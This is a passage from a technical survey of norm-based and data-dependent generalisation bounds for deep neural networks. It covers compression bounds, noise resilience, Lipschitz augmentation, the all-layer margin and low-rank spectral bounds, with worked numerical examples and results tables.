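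It is unclear whether a fixed input dimension d makes learning easier. Vardi and colleagues show that, under the Frobenius limit, a wide network can shatter about $(tFB/\epsilon)\sqrt d$ points if d is not too large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives 2,800 points when $tFB/\epsilon=100$ and d = 784, while the upper bound is 10,000.

### Activations and architectures for which spectral norms are enough

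The construction above depends on the ReLU's kink at zero. With the activation $\sigma(z)=z^2$, spectral norms are enough, and the linear case already contains the proof. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the output weights v on its diagonal. The network computes

$$v^\top\sigma(Ax)=x^\top A^\top DA\,x=\big\langle A^\top DA,\;xx^\top\big\rangle,$$

which is a linear function of the matrix $xx^\top$. The weight matrix $A^\top DA$ has a Frobenius norm of at most $s^2t$, and $xx^\top$ has a Frobenius norm of $\|x\|^2$. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most $s^2t\,\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^4}/n$, whatever the width. This still averages over the examples, though the fourth power gives long inputs more weight.

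Vardi and colleagues prove a general version for activations with a power series $\sigma(z)=\sum_ja_jz^j$. The complexity is at most

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j\ge1}|a_j|\,(sB)^j.$$

The sum can be very large for activations close to the ReLU. One of the paper's examples is a smoothed ReLU with a parameter that controls how sharply it bends. With t = sB = 1, the estimated sum is about 2 when this parameter is 1 and about 13,700 when it is 3. Reducing the complexity to 0.1 then takes about 410 training examples in the first case and 19 billion in the second.

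The result extends to deeper networks if every activation is the same power function, but the norms are then raised to very high powers. With three hidden layers that use squared activations and have weight matrices of spectral norm 2, the weights contribute a factor of $2^{14}$, or about 16,000. Some factor of this kind is unavoidable because the outputs can be that large.

Convolutional layers avoid the problem in another way, even with a ReLU. If one filter produces all the hidden units, the units cannot each have their own random signs. Every row of A contains the same filter, so the spectral norm also limits the filter's Euclidean norm. Vardi and colleagues show that $2O(stB/\epsilon)^2$ examples are enough, where O is the largest number of patches that contain any one pixel. For a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, O is 9. They do not know whether the factor O is necessary.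 If max-pooling replaces the output weights, a factor logarithmic in the width is unavoidable.

### One Frobenius norm, at an exponential price

For deeper networks, the first layer is the only one that needs a Frobenius limit. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, assume inputs of length at most 1, a first layer with Frobenius norm at most F, and later layers whose spectral norms multiply to at most Λ. The Rademacher complexity is then at most ε if

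$$n\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{\Lambda F}{\epsilon}\Big)^{c\,\Lambda^2F^2/\epsilon^2}.$$

Neither depth nor width appears in the formula, and the activations can be any 1-Lipschitz functions that send zero to zero. But with Λ = F = 1, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the formula requires $10^{100}$ examples.

The proof first reduces the rank of the first layer. Its squared singular values sum to at most $F^2$, so at most $\Lambda^2F^2/\epsilon^2$ of them can be as large as $\epsilon/\Lambda$. Setting the smaller ones to zero changes the network's output by at most $\epsilon$. The rest of the network is then a $\Lambda$-Lipschitz function of at most $\Lambda^2F^2/\epsilon^2$ numbers. Magen and Shamir cover all such functions, and the logarithm of the cover's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

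The exponential dependence cannot be removed at this level of generality. Magen and Shamir construct a single Λ-Lipschitz function that, applied after matrices with Frobenius norm at most F, can shatter $\exp(c\Lambda^2F^2/\epsilon^2)$ points. However, their function depends on all units jointly, and the matrices are exponentially wide. Vardi and colleagues show that about $(tFB/\epsilon)^2$ examples suffice for networks with one hidden layer and an activation applied to each unit separately. For deeper ReLU networks, these results do not settle whether one Frobenius norm and the spectral norms could give a bound without the exponential.

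### Reference matrices and learning without uniform guarantees

Bounding the Frobenius distance from a nonzero reference matrix M can fail to give any generalisation guarantee. For any N and any ε up to 1/4, Magen and Shamir find a reference matrix with spectral norm $2\sqrt2\,\epsilon$ and a 1-Lipschitz function f such that the functions $x\mapsto f(Ax)$ with $\|A-M\|_F\le1$ shatter N points of length at most 1. In their construction, Mx identifies which of the N points x is, and (A − M)x encodes the labels of all N points, so f only has to look up the right label.

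The 2017 theorem allows nonzero reference matrices without contradicting this, because it measures the distance from them in the (2,1) norm. The change A − M has one nonzero column with N entries, so its (2,1) norm can be as large as $\sqrt N$ even though its Frobenius norm is at most 1. The larger norm is therefore useful here, although it is unnecessary for one hidden layer with zero references.

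Activations that act on each unit separately allow better results. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, Magen and Shamir prove a bound that uses the Frobenius distance and does not depend on width. For the path norm from the previous section, Lei and Xie prove lower bounds that match their 2026 upper bounds up to a constant factor, including when the initial weights are nonzero.

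Magen and Shamir also describe a class that is easy to learn even though it has no uniform guarantee. It consists of linear predictors $x\mapsto Ax$ with $\|A-M\|_F\le1$, where $M$ is a fixed reference matrix, and the loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz. For some losses and choices of $M$, this class can shatter any number of points if the matrices are large enough, so no sample size guarantees that the training loss is close to the expected loss for all the matrices at once. Yet stochastic gradient descent on $n$ examples finds a matrix whose expected loss is, on average, at most $1/\sqrt n$ above the best in the class, whatever the size of the matrices.

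## Replacing worst-case norms with quantities measured on the training data

Any bound proved using only the spectral norms of the weights must include their product. But a trained network's features and derivatives, measured on the training data, are often far smaller than the worst case allows. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether averages over the data could replace worst-case Lipschitz constants, and several papers gave partial answers between 2018 and 2021.

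Most of these papers measure two things, the norm of the features at each layer and the interlayer Jacobian. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives, at one example, of a later layer's output with respect to an earlier layer's. In a ReLU network, it is a product of weight matrices with the rows of inactive units set to zero. Its spectral norm never exceeds the product of the layers' spectral norms, and can be much smaller. In the earlier example of two layers that stretch different coordinates, the Jacobian's norm is at most 10, while the product is 100.

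### Why the measurements cannot go straight into the proof

Equation A.3 in the 2017 proof contains the largest features that any network in the class can produce. The Rademacher guarantee does not allow us to avoid this worst case by keeping only networks whose features are small on the training examples, because the class would then depend on the sample. The guarantee's proof compares the training set with a second, imaginary sample from the same source and relies on swapping examples between the two without affecting the result. This step fails if the training examples determine the class, because swapping them can then change the class.

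Small derivatives at the training inputs do not by themselves guarantee good performance on new inputs. Suppose a function returns the correct label within a tiny distance of each training input and a wrong label everywhere else. It makes no training errors, and its derivative at every training input is zero, but it is almost always wrong on new inputs. A proof that relies on small derivatives on the training set must therefore also show that they stay small on new examples.

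The grid of limits in Lemma A.9 does not solve this problem, because feature norms and Jacobians change with the input, unlike weight norms.

### A bound for a compressed network

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) avoid the problem by bounding the error of a compressed version of the trained network. The compressed network has few parameters, and the bound depends on how many. Quantities measured on the training data determine how far each layer can be compressed.

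Their starting point is that trained layers pass on signals better than noise. Let $g_{i-1}(x)$ be the features entering layer i. If we add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\|g_{i-1}(x)\|$ to every entry, the mean squared change in $A_ig_{i-1}(x)$, relative to its own squared length, is

$$\frac{\|A_i\|_F^2\,\|g_{i-1}(x)\|^2}{\|A_ig_{i-1}(x)\|^2}.$$

The layer cushion $\mu_i$ is the smallest value of $\|A_i x\| / (\|A_i\|_F \|x\|)$ over the training examples, where $A_i$ is the layer's weight matrix and $x$ is the layer's input. A random matrix of width $W$ amplifies signal and noise about equally, so its cushion is about $1/\sqrt W$. The cushion is larger if the features point in directions that the layer stretches strongly.

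To compress a layer, Arora and colleagues choose k random matrices $M_1,\dots,M_k$ with entries of ±1 before seeing the data. They store only the k sums of entrywise products $\langle A_i,M_l\rangle$ and rebuild the layer as

$$\widehat A_i=\frac1k\sum_{l=1}^k\langle A_i,M_l\rangle M_l.$$

Each term has mean $A_i$, so the average approaches $A_i$ as k grows, much as in Maurey's argument. The error behaves like Gaussian noise spread over all directions, and later layers tend to shrink it. Arora and colleagues injected noise with 10% of the features' norm into various layers of VGG-19, a trained image classifier. The noise shrank rapidly relative to the features as it passed through later layers.

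Three more quantities describe this shrinking. The minimal interlayer cushion $\mu_{i\to}$ applies the same ratio to the Jacobians from layer i to all later layers, and it is at most one over the square root of layer i's width. The activation contraction c is the largest factor by which a ReLU layer shortens a vector on the training set. A smoothness condition requires the network to respond almost linearly to the compression error. With high probability, the compressed network's test error is then at most the original network's fraction of training margins up to γ plus

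$$\widetilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{c^2L^2\max_x\|F(x)\|^2}{\gamma^2n}\sum_{i=1}^L\frac1{\mu_i^2\mu_{i\to}^2}}\right).$$

The formula contains no product over layers. Each term of the sum acts as an effective number of parameters. For a random layer of width 1,000 whose interlayer cushion is as large as possible, the term is 1,000 × 1,000, the actual number of weights. If training raises the layer cushion to 0.3, the term falls to about 11,000.

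Arora and colleagues calculated the corresponding terms for VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10 to a validation accuracy of 92.45%. Their version for convolutional layers has extra factors for the filter size and for how evenly the Jacobian spreads over the image.

| Layer | Effective parameters | Actual parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,645 | 1,728 | 95% |
| 4 | 644,654 | 147,456 | 437% |
| 6 | 3,457,882 | 589,824 | 586% |
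| 9 | 36,921 | 1,179,648 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 22,735 | 2,359,296 | 0.96% |
| 15 | 26,584 | 2,359,296 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 5,052 | 262,144 | 1.9% |

The later layers, which hold most of the weights, compress to a few per cent of their size, but layers 4 and 6 would need more numbers than they have weights. By the same measure, the 2017 bound, the closest of the earlier norm-based bounds, is about $10^{15}$. The new bound is far smaller but still vacuous, because with 50,000 training examples layer 6 alone contributes $\sqrt{3{,}457{,}882/50{,}000}\approx8.3$. The ratio of scores to margin can lower this to 5.9 at best.

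These figures also leave out depth, logarithms and constants. For a network of ten fully connected layers of width 1,000, trained on 60,000 examples, the paper's explicit parameter count multiplies every term by at least 180,000. The 11,000 effective parameters of the layer above would become about 2 billion, making the proof's "compressed" layer far larger than the original.

The guarantee does not cover the original network, because the two networks need to agree only on the training examples. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, remove this limitation by requiring a random compression that preserves the scores, with probability at least $1-1/n$, on any possible example whose cushions and other measurements stay within given limits. Their theorem bounds the original network's error using essentially the same measurements. If no training margin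 is below γ, the bound also uses the complexity term itself instead of its square root, so a term of 0.01 adds about 0.01 rather than 0.1, apart from constants. This improves the bound only when the term is below 1.

Both papers' bounds use quantities measured on the worst training example. One can ignore a small fraction of outliers by adding that fraction to the error bound. Grønlund and colleagues allow each of the 2L + 1 measurements to have its own outliers, and add the sum of the fractions to the bound.

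### Noise resilience and small pre-activations

*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves a bound for the original network by showing that the properties measured on the training data carry over to new examples. The proof adds Gaussian noise to the weights, as the earlier PAC-Bayes proof does, but it only requires that most draws of the noise be harmless for each input separately. This weaker requirement avoids the product of spectral norms.

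They work through the network in order. Suppose that the features and Jacobians of the first few layers are well behaved on most new examples. Noise then has little effect on the corresponding quantities at the next layer, both on training examples and on new ones. A PAC-Bayes bound shows that the noisy quantities generalise, and the small effect of the noise transfers this result to the original network. The argument then moves up one layer. Each step adds to the error bound, which is why the result contains an explicit factor for depth:

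$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{L}{\sigma^\ast}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i\|A_i-A_i^{(0)}\|_F^2}{n}}\right).$$

Here $A_i^{(0)}$ are the initial weights and $\sigma^\ast$ is the largest noise level that the argument allows.

The difficulty is the kink in the ReLU. The proof keeps the noise so small that no unit switches between active and inactive, because the network then responds to noise in a predictable way. A unit's pre-activation is its value before the ReLU. Noise of size σ in the weights of layer j changes a pre-activation at layer i by about σ times the norm of the features entering layer j, times the length of the unit's row in the Jacobian from j to i. If $\alpha_{j-1}$ and $\zeta_{i\leftarrow j}$ are the largest such norms and lengths on the training set, and $p_i$ is the smallest absolute pre-activation at layer i, the noise level can be at most about

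$$\sigma^\ast\approx\min_i\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\le i}\zeta_{i\leftarrow j}\,\alpha_{j-1}}.$$

Similar conditions protect the margin, the feature norms and the Jacobians.

The minimum $p_i$ runs over every unit and every training example, so a single unit with a pre-activation close to zero on one example is enough to make the bound useless. A network with 27 hidden layers of 40 units has about 65 million pre-activations on 60,000 examples. If their absolute values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would typically be around $1.5\times10^{-8}$.

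Nagarajan and Kolter measured these terms for networks of width 40 trained on MNIST. All the terms except the one with pre-activations were typically between 1 and 100 and grew with depth like $1.57^L$. The comparable term with the product of spectral norms reached between $10^3$ and $10^5$ and grew like $2.15^L$. Over 28 layers, the second rate produces about 6,700 times as much growth as the first.

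At moderate depth, the full bound was orders of magnitude larger than the 2017 bound because of the small pre-activations. At 28 layers, it was smaller in 12 runs with different training settings. Leaving out the 5% of training examples with the smallest pre-activations would reduce the problematic term to around $10^4$, and ignoring half the units in each layer would reduce it to around 100. Neither variant is a valid bound, but they show that a small share of the pre-activations accounts for most of the term's size.

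### Lipschitz augmentation: limits inside the loss

Wei and Ma keep the function class fixed and change the loss instead. Their Lipschitz augmentation raises the loss of any example whose features or Jacobians are too large. A soft indicator measures whether a quantity t exceeds its limit κ:

$$I_\kappa(t)=\begin{cases}1&t\le\kappa,\\2-t/\kappa&\kappa\le t\le2\kappa,\\0&t\ge2\kappa.\end{cases}$$

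Like the ramp loss, it has no jumps. Let $z(x)$ be the original loss, between 0 and 1, let $h_i(x)$ be the output of layer i, and let $J_{j\leftarrow i}(x)$ be the Jacobian of layers i to j. The augmented loss is

$$\tilde z(x)=1+(z(x)-1)\prod_iI_{s_i}\big(\|h_i(x)\|\big)\prod_{i\le j}I_{\kappa_{j\leftarrow i}}\big(\|J_{j\leftarrow i}(x)\|_\sigma\big).$$

If every quantity is within its limit, all the indicators equal 1 and $\tilde z=z$. If the original loss is 0.25 and one Jacobian is 1.5 times its limit, the corresponding indicator is 0.5 and the loss rises to $1-0.75\times0.5=0.625$. If any quantity is at least twice its limit, the loss is 1. The augmented loss is never below the original, so an upper bound on its average over new examples is also an upper bound on the original's average.

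Setting the limits to the largest values measured on the training set leaves the training loss unchanged. Because the limits are constants in the loss, a union bound over a grid of limit values allows them to be chosen after training.

Each derivative of the final output is a product of derivatives of the intermediate layers, and Wei and Ma control every factor in that product by limiting the Jacobians between all pairs of layers. They first tried the seemingly simpler approach of limiting only the derivatives of the final output, but the factors depend on the features, so the indicator itself could change abruptly. They count matrices and activations as separate layers, so a network with ten weight matrices has 19 layers and 190 such Jacobians.

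The augmented loss is no longer a simple chain of layers, because its indicators use the outputs and derivatives of many layers at once. Wei and Ma therefore extend the covering argument to general computational graphs, covering both the layers and their derivatives. In the simplified theorem, t is the largest norm of any training input or hidden feature vector, σ is the largest norm of any interlayer Jacobian on the training set, and both are at least 1. If every training example has a margin of at least γ, the test error is at most

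$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{\big(\frac\sigma\gamma+L^3\sigma^2\big)\,t\,\big(1+\sum_i\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}+L^2\sigma\big(1+\sum_i\|A_i\|_{1,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}+L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right),$$

where $\|A_i\|_{1,1}$ is the sum of the absolute entries. The term with $\sigma t/\gamma$ has the same role as the spectral product in the 2017 bound. The other terms come mainly from controlling the derivatives.

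Suppose that every layer has spectral norm 2, and that σ = 2 and γ = 1. With ten layers, $\sigma/\gamma$ is 2 but $L^3\sigma^2$ is 4,000. The corresponding factor in the 2017 bound is $2^9=512$, so the new bound is worse. If we ignore constants, the second term and differences in how the bounds measure features, the new bound is smaller only with 15 or more layers. The full theorem is less crude because it has separate limits for each pair of layers.

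The activation's derivative must change gradually. With a ReLU, the Jacobian jumps when a pre-activation crosses zero, so even a very small change in the features can cause a large change in the Jacobian's indicator. Adding limits on the pre-activations repairs the proof but brings back the term that made Nagarajan and Kolter's bound so large.

Lipschitz augmentation uses the features and Jacobians of the trained network instead of worst-case bounds over the weights. But it replaces the 2017 theorem's average over examples with a maximum, so a single example with a large input norm or a large Jacobian can increase the whole bound.

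### The all-layer margin

*Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2021) recovers an average over examples by replacing the usual margin, which measures how far the final scores are from a mistake, with an all-layer margin. The all-layer margin is how much one must disturb the computation, at all layers together, to cause a mistake.

Write the network as a chain of functions $f_1,\dots,f_k$, and give each layer a perturbation vector $\delta_i$. The perturbed features are

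$$h_0=x,\qquad h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|.$$

Multiplying by $\|h_{i-1}\|$ makes each perturbation relative to the size of the features entering that layer. The all-layer margin of an example is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong:

$$m_F(x,y)=\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k}\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}\quad\text{such that the perturbed network misclassifies }(x,y).$$

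It is zero if the network misclassifies the example. For a linear classifier with two classes and inputs of length 1, it equals the ordinary margin on every correctly classified example.

A chain of single positive weights $w_1,\dots,w_L$ shows how the two margins differ in deeper networks. Suppose the input is 1 and a positive output is correct. The ordinary margin is then the product of the weights. To cause a mistake, a perturbation must cancel at least one weight, and cancelling the smallest requires the smallest perturbation, so the all-layer margin is $\min_iw_i$. With ten weights of 2, the ordinary margin is 1,024 and the all-layer margin is 2.

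### Why the all-layer margin is easy to cover

Small changes to the layers cannot change the all-layer margin much. For two networks $F$ and $\widehat F$ with layers $f_i$ and $\hat f_i$, every example satisfies

$$|m_F(x,y)-m_{\widehat F}(x,y)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_i\|f_i-\hat f_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2},$$

where $\|f\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest ratio of output length to input length. For a matrix this is the spectral norm.

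To prove this, take the smallest perturbation $\delta^\ast$ that makes F wrong, and let $h_i$ be the perturbed features. In $\widehat F$, use the perturbation

$$\hat\delta_i=\delta_i^\ast+\frac{f_i(h_{i-1})-\hat f_i(h_{i-1})}{\|h_{i-1}\|}.$$

The additional part corrects for the difference between the two layers, so $\widehat F$ produces the same features $h_i$ at every layer and makes the same mistake. The added vector at layer $i$ has length at most $\|f_i-\hat f_i\|_{\mathrm{op}}$. By the triangle inequality, $m_{\widehat F}$ exceeds $m_F$ by at most the right-hand side above. Exchanging the two networks proves the inequality in the other direction.

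The correction happens at the layer where the error arises, so later layers do not multiply the error as they do in the 2017 induction. Covers of the separate layers at scales $\varepsilon_i$ give a cover of the all-layer margins at scale $\sqrt{\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}$.

Suppose the log covering number of layer i is at most $C_i^2/\varepsilon_i^2$, and the squared errors $\varepsilon_i^2$ add up to $\varepsilon^2$. Choosing $\varepsilon_i^2$ proportional to $C_i$ minimises the sum of these bounds, which is then $(\sum_iC_i)^2/\varepsilon^2$. For L equal layers, the complexity therefore grows like L, instead of the $L^{3/2}$ that results when the errors themselves add up.

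The cover must work for every possible input, not just the training sample, which requires larger weight norms. For matrices of width W, Wei and Ma take $C_i$ to be about $\sqrt{\ln W}$ times the smaller of $\sqrt W\,\|A_i-M_i\|_F$ and the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $A_i-M_i'$, where the reference matrices $M_i$ and $M_i'$ are fixed in advance. If the references are the same, neither expression is smaller than the (2,1) norm in the 2017 bound.

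### Averaging over the training examples

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class with no training errors has a test error of at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sum_iC_i}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac1{m_F(x_j,y_j)^2}}\;\ln^2n\;+\;\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln n}{n}.$$

The second square root is the quadratic mean of $1/m$ over the training examples. If 99 examples have $m = 1$ and one has $m = 0.1$, the mean of $1/m^2$ is $(99 + 100)/100 = 1.99$, so the quadratic mean is 1.41. The largest value of $1/m$ is 10, so a bound that used it instead would be about seven times larger.

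The quadratic mean comes from choosing a threshold for the margin. Write Q for the mean of $1/m^2$ and C for $\sum_iC_i$. At most a fraction $\tau^2Q$ of the examples can have an all-layer margin below τ, since each such example adds more than $1/\tau^2$ to the sum. A 2010 theorem by Srebro and colleagues, for smooth losses whose training average is small, gives a complexity term of order $C^2\ln^2n/(\tau^2n)$. The best τ makes these two amounts equal, and their sum is then of order $C\sqrt{Q/n}\,\ln n$. This calculation gives one logarithm fewer than the printed theorem. The ordinary margin guarantee would give a complexity term of order $C/(\tau\sqrt n)$, and the final bound would shrink only like $n^{-1/3}$.

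Wei and Ma also prove versions with higher powers of $1/m$. With the $q$th power, the bound shrinks like $n^{-q/(q+2)}$ up to logarithmic factors, so $q = 6$ gives $n^{-3/4}$. But as $q$ grows, the $q$th root of the mean of $1/m^q$ moves towards the value of $1/m$ for the worst example. In the case above, this root is 4.64 for $q = 6$.

Even with q = 2, one example with a very small m can substantially raise the mean. If 49,999 examples have m = 1 and one has m = 0.001, the quadratic mean of 1/m is about 4.6. A misclassified training example has m = 0, which makes the sum infinite, so the theorem requires zero training error. A version for smooth activations allows training errors but adds 1.5 times the training error to the bound.

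### Bounding the all-layer margin with features and Jacobians

The minimum in the definition is hard to compute. Searching for a perturbation that causes a mistake gives only an upper bound on m, but the theorem requires a lower bound, so Wei and Ma derive one from measurable quantities.

Let $s_{i-1}(x)$ be the norm of the features entering weight matrix i, let $J_i(x)$ be the Jacobian from that matrix's output to the scores, and let $\gamma(x)$ be the ordinary margin. A small perturbation $\delta_i$ changes the matrix's output by $\|\delta_i\|s_{i-1}(x)$, and therefore changes the margin by at most about $\|J_i(x)\|_\sigma\,s_{i-1}(x)\|\delta_i\|$. The prediction survives as long as these changes add up to less than $\gamma(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gives approximately

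$$\frac1{m_F(x,y)}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{s_{i-1}(x)\,\|J_i(x)\|_\sigma}{\gamma(x)}\right)^2}.$$

For the chain with weights 2 and 3, the two ratios are 1 × 3/6 = 1/2 and 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.60, and its reciprocal gives the estimate m ≥ 1.66. The true value is 2.

All three quantities come from the same example. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by 10 multiplies both its features and its margin by 10, so their ratio doesn't change. Lipschitz augmentation combines the largest feature norm in the training set with the smallest margin, even if they belong to different examples. If the training set contains both the original input and the scaled one, the ratio Lipschitz augmentation gets from the pair is ten times the ratio for either input alone.

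The estimate treats the network as linear near x. To make it rigorous, Wei and Ma again assume a smooth activation and add terms for how quickly the Jacobians change. Call the resulting quantity for layer i $\kappa_i(x,y)$. It contains the ratio above and sums over pairs and triples of layers, so it can grow polynomially with depth even if all the Jacobians stay small. For q = 2, the bound on the test error is of order

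$$\frac{\ln^2n}{\sqrt n}\left(\sum_i\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\kappa_i(x_j,y_j)^2\Big)^{1/3}C_i^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

This bound averages over examples and uses the trained network's own features and Jacobians. The factors $C_i$ are still worst-case because they have to cover all weight matrices within the norm limits.

For ReLU networks, the theorem holds in terms of $m_F$ itself and avoids the dependence on small pre-activations that loosens Nagarajan and Kolter's bound. However, the lower bounds on $m_F$ that Wei and Ma mention for this case depend on either inverse pre-activations or the product of the weight norms. The theorem therefore improves on its predecessors in principle, but calculating a guarantee from it is difficult.

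### Batch normalisation and regularisers

Wei and Ma tested the leading term of their Lipschitz-augmentation bound on a 16-layer WideResNet, a residual network with wide layers, trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they multiplied the feature norm after each of three blocks by the norm of the Jacobian from there to the output, added the products and divided by the margin. They compared the 100 largest values with and without batch normalisation, and found that the sum "blows up" without it. Test error was 4.43% with batch normalisation and 6.65% without. The direction of both changes agrees with the bound, but a comparison of two training methods cannot show that the smaller Jacobians caused the lower error.

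Training networks to improve the measured quantities is a more direct test. Wei and Ma penalised the squared derivatives of the margin with respect to several hidden layers whenever they exceeded 0.1. For the all-layer margin, they used a method similar to adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to increase the loss. Their method instead alters the features at many layers, using one gradient step to find perturbations that increase the loss, and then updates the weights using the perturbed network.

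| Regulariser | Network and setting | Error without | Error with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | WideResNet-16, low learning rate | 5.98% | 5.46% |
| Jacobian penalty | WideResNet-16, no data augmentation | 10.44% | 8.25% |
| Jacobian penalty | WideResNet-16, layer instead of batch normalisation | 6.20% | 5.57% |
| All-layer margin | WideResNet-16-10, standard training | 4.15% | 3.42% |
| All-layer margin | WideResNet-16-10, no data augmentation | 9.59% | 6.74% |
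| All-layer margin | WideResNet-16-10, 20% random labels | 9.43% | 6.72% |
| All-layer margin | WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 3.82% | 3.00% |
| All-layer margin | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.85% | 17.78% |
| All-layer margin | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, no data augmentation | 30.04% | 24.67% |

All rows except the last two use CIFAR-10. The all-layer method lowered the error in all ten settings in the paper's main comparison, with the largest gains on CIFAR-100 without data augmentation. Dropout also disturbs hidden layers, but at random, and it did not give the same improvement. The all-layer margin figures are the best validation errors during single training runs, so they are somewhat optimistic for both methods, and small differences may be chance.

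The same idea extends to inputs that an attacker has slightly altered. An example's margin is then the smallest all-layer margin among its permitted alterations, and the covering argument does not change. Adding the hidden-layer perturbations to standard adversarial training lowered the error on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 48.75% to 45.94% for the 16-layer network and from 45.47% to 42.38% for the 28-layer network.

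These gains are good evidence that stability at hidden layers matters for generalisation, but only weak evidence about the value of the bounds, because a regulariser can work well even if the constants in the theorem behind it are enormous.

### Values below 1

None of these five papers reports a bound below 1 for a trained network. A short calculation shows how far above 1 the all-layer margin bound is, even for the most favourable network.

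In a network without biases whose activations send zero to zero, one can always cause a mistake by cancelling the output of a single layer. The scores are then all zero, which counts as an error. Cancelling layer i takes a perturbation of at most $\|A_i\|_\sigma$, so no all-layer margin exceeds the smallest spectral norm. With zero reference matrices, each $C_i$ is at least $\sqrt{\ln W}$ times the spectral norm of its layer. The main term of the bound is therefore at least

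$$\frac{L\sqrt{\ln W}\,\ln n}{\sqrt n},$$

even with every hidden constant set to 1 and only one logarithm of n. For ten layers of width 1,000, this is below 1 only if n exceeds about 90,000. The constants in the proof multiply the term by roughly 100, which raises the minimum to about 3 billion examples. Reference matrices close to the trained weights can lower it, since they reduce $C_i$ without affecting the margins.

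## Bounds that use the rank and spectrum of weights and features

The data-dependent bounds so far, including the all-layer margin, measure a layer's features by their lengths and ignore their directions. Two feature matrices can have the same root-mean-square norm even if one puts every example on a single line and the other spreads the examples over a thousand perpendicular directions. The next layer is much less able to fit noise in the first case, because only its effect on one direction matters.

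### What an average norm leaves out

Let $G$ be a feature matrix with one row per training example, and let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of $G^\top G$. Each eigenvalue is the total squared size of the features along the corresponding eigenvector. The eigenvalues add up to $\|G\|_F^2$, so a bound that uses the root-mean-square norm of the features depends on them only through this sum.

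An alternative is to choose a threshold τ, ignore the directions below it, and add up logarithms for the rest:

$$D_\tau=\frac12\sum_{k:\,\lambda_k\ge\tau}\ln\frac{4\lambda_k}{\tau}.$$

| Eigenvalues | Sum | Number above τ = 4 | $D_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 4 | 6.4 |

The difference grows with the number of directions. One eigenvalue of 1,000 and a thousand eigenvalues of 1 have the same sum, but at τ = 0.5 the sums of logarithms are 4.5 and 1,040.

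The threshold τ sets how precisely the network is described. If the features barely extend in some direction, changing the weights along it hardly changes the output, so a coarse description can leave that direction out. The result therefore means little without the threshold. At τ = 30 the order in the table reverses, because no eigenvalue in the second list counts and its total is 0, while the total for the first list is 1.3.

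### Weights close to low rank

The first bounds to exploit such structure used the spectrum of the weights. The bound of Pinto and colleagues requires every weight matrix to have exactly low rank and contains a constant raised to the power L. Ledent and colleagues remove that exponential factor and cover matrices with many small but nonzero singular values.

They measure a matrix by the Schatten p-norm from the lower bounds of Golowich and colleagues, but allow p below 1, which makes it a quasi-norm. Its pth power, $\|A\|_{\mathrm{sc},p}^p=\sum_k\sigma_k^p$ with singular values $\sigma_k$, approaches the rank as p approaches 0. Dividing by the largest singular value gives a soft rank,

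$$s=\frac{\|A\|_{\mathrm{sc},p}^p}{\|A\|_\sigma^p}=\sum_k\Big(\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1}\Big)^p.$$

Small values of p are natural for deep networks. In a linear network, where A is the product of L weight matrices, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is $L\,\|A\|_{\mathrm{sc},p}^p$ with p = 2/L. Penalising squared weights in a deep linear network therefore penalises something close to the rank of A.

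The proof for one layer splits the matrix at a singular value t. Suppose A has m rows and d columns, its quasi-norm is at most a, and every input has length at most B. At most $a^p/t^p$ singular values exceed t, so the part of A above t has low rank, and counting parameters gives a log covering number of about $(m+d)\,a^p/t^p$. The part below t has a squared Frobenius norm of at most $t^2\min(m,d)$, and a norm-based cover costs about $t^2\min(m,d)B^2/\varepsilon^2$. Choosing t to balance the two costs gives, up to logarithms,

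$$\ln\mathcal N\;\lesssim\;(m+d)\Big(\frac{aB}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{2p/(p+2)}.$$

This grows at most like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in Lemma 3.2, but the layer's dimensions appear outside the logarithm. The maximum input norm B replaces the average because the cover must be accurate on every example.

For a ReLU network with layer widths $w_0,\dots,w_L$, zero reference matrices and the same p in every layer, the bound on the generalisation gap is

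$$\widetilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^3}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac Ln\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{LBP}{\gamma}\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}s_i^{\frac2{p+2}}\,(w_i+w_{i-1})^{1+\frac p{p+2}}}\right),$$

where P is the product of the spectral norms and $s_i$ is the soft rank of layer i. The full theorem allows a different p in each layer, chosen after training.

At p = 0 the spectral product disappears and each layer contributes $(w_i+w_{i-1})$ times its rank. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10 then needs about 2 million examples, ignoring logarithms, compared with 100 million under ordinary parameter counting. As p increases, small singular values contribute less to the bound, but the spectral product contributes more.

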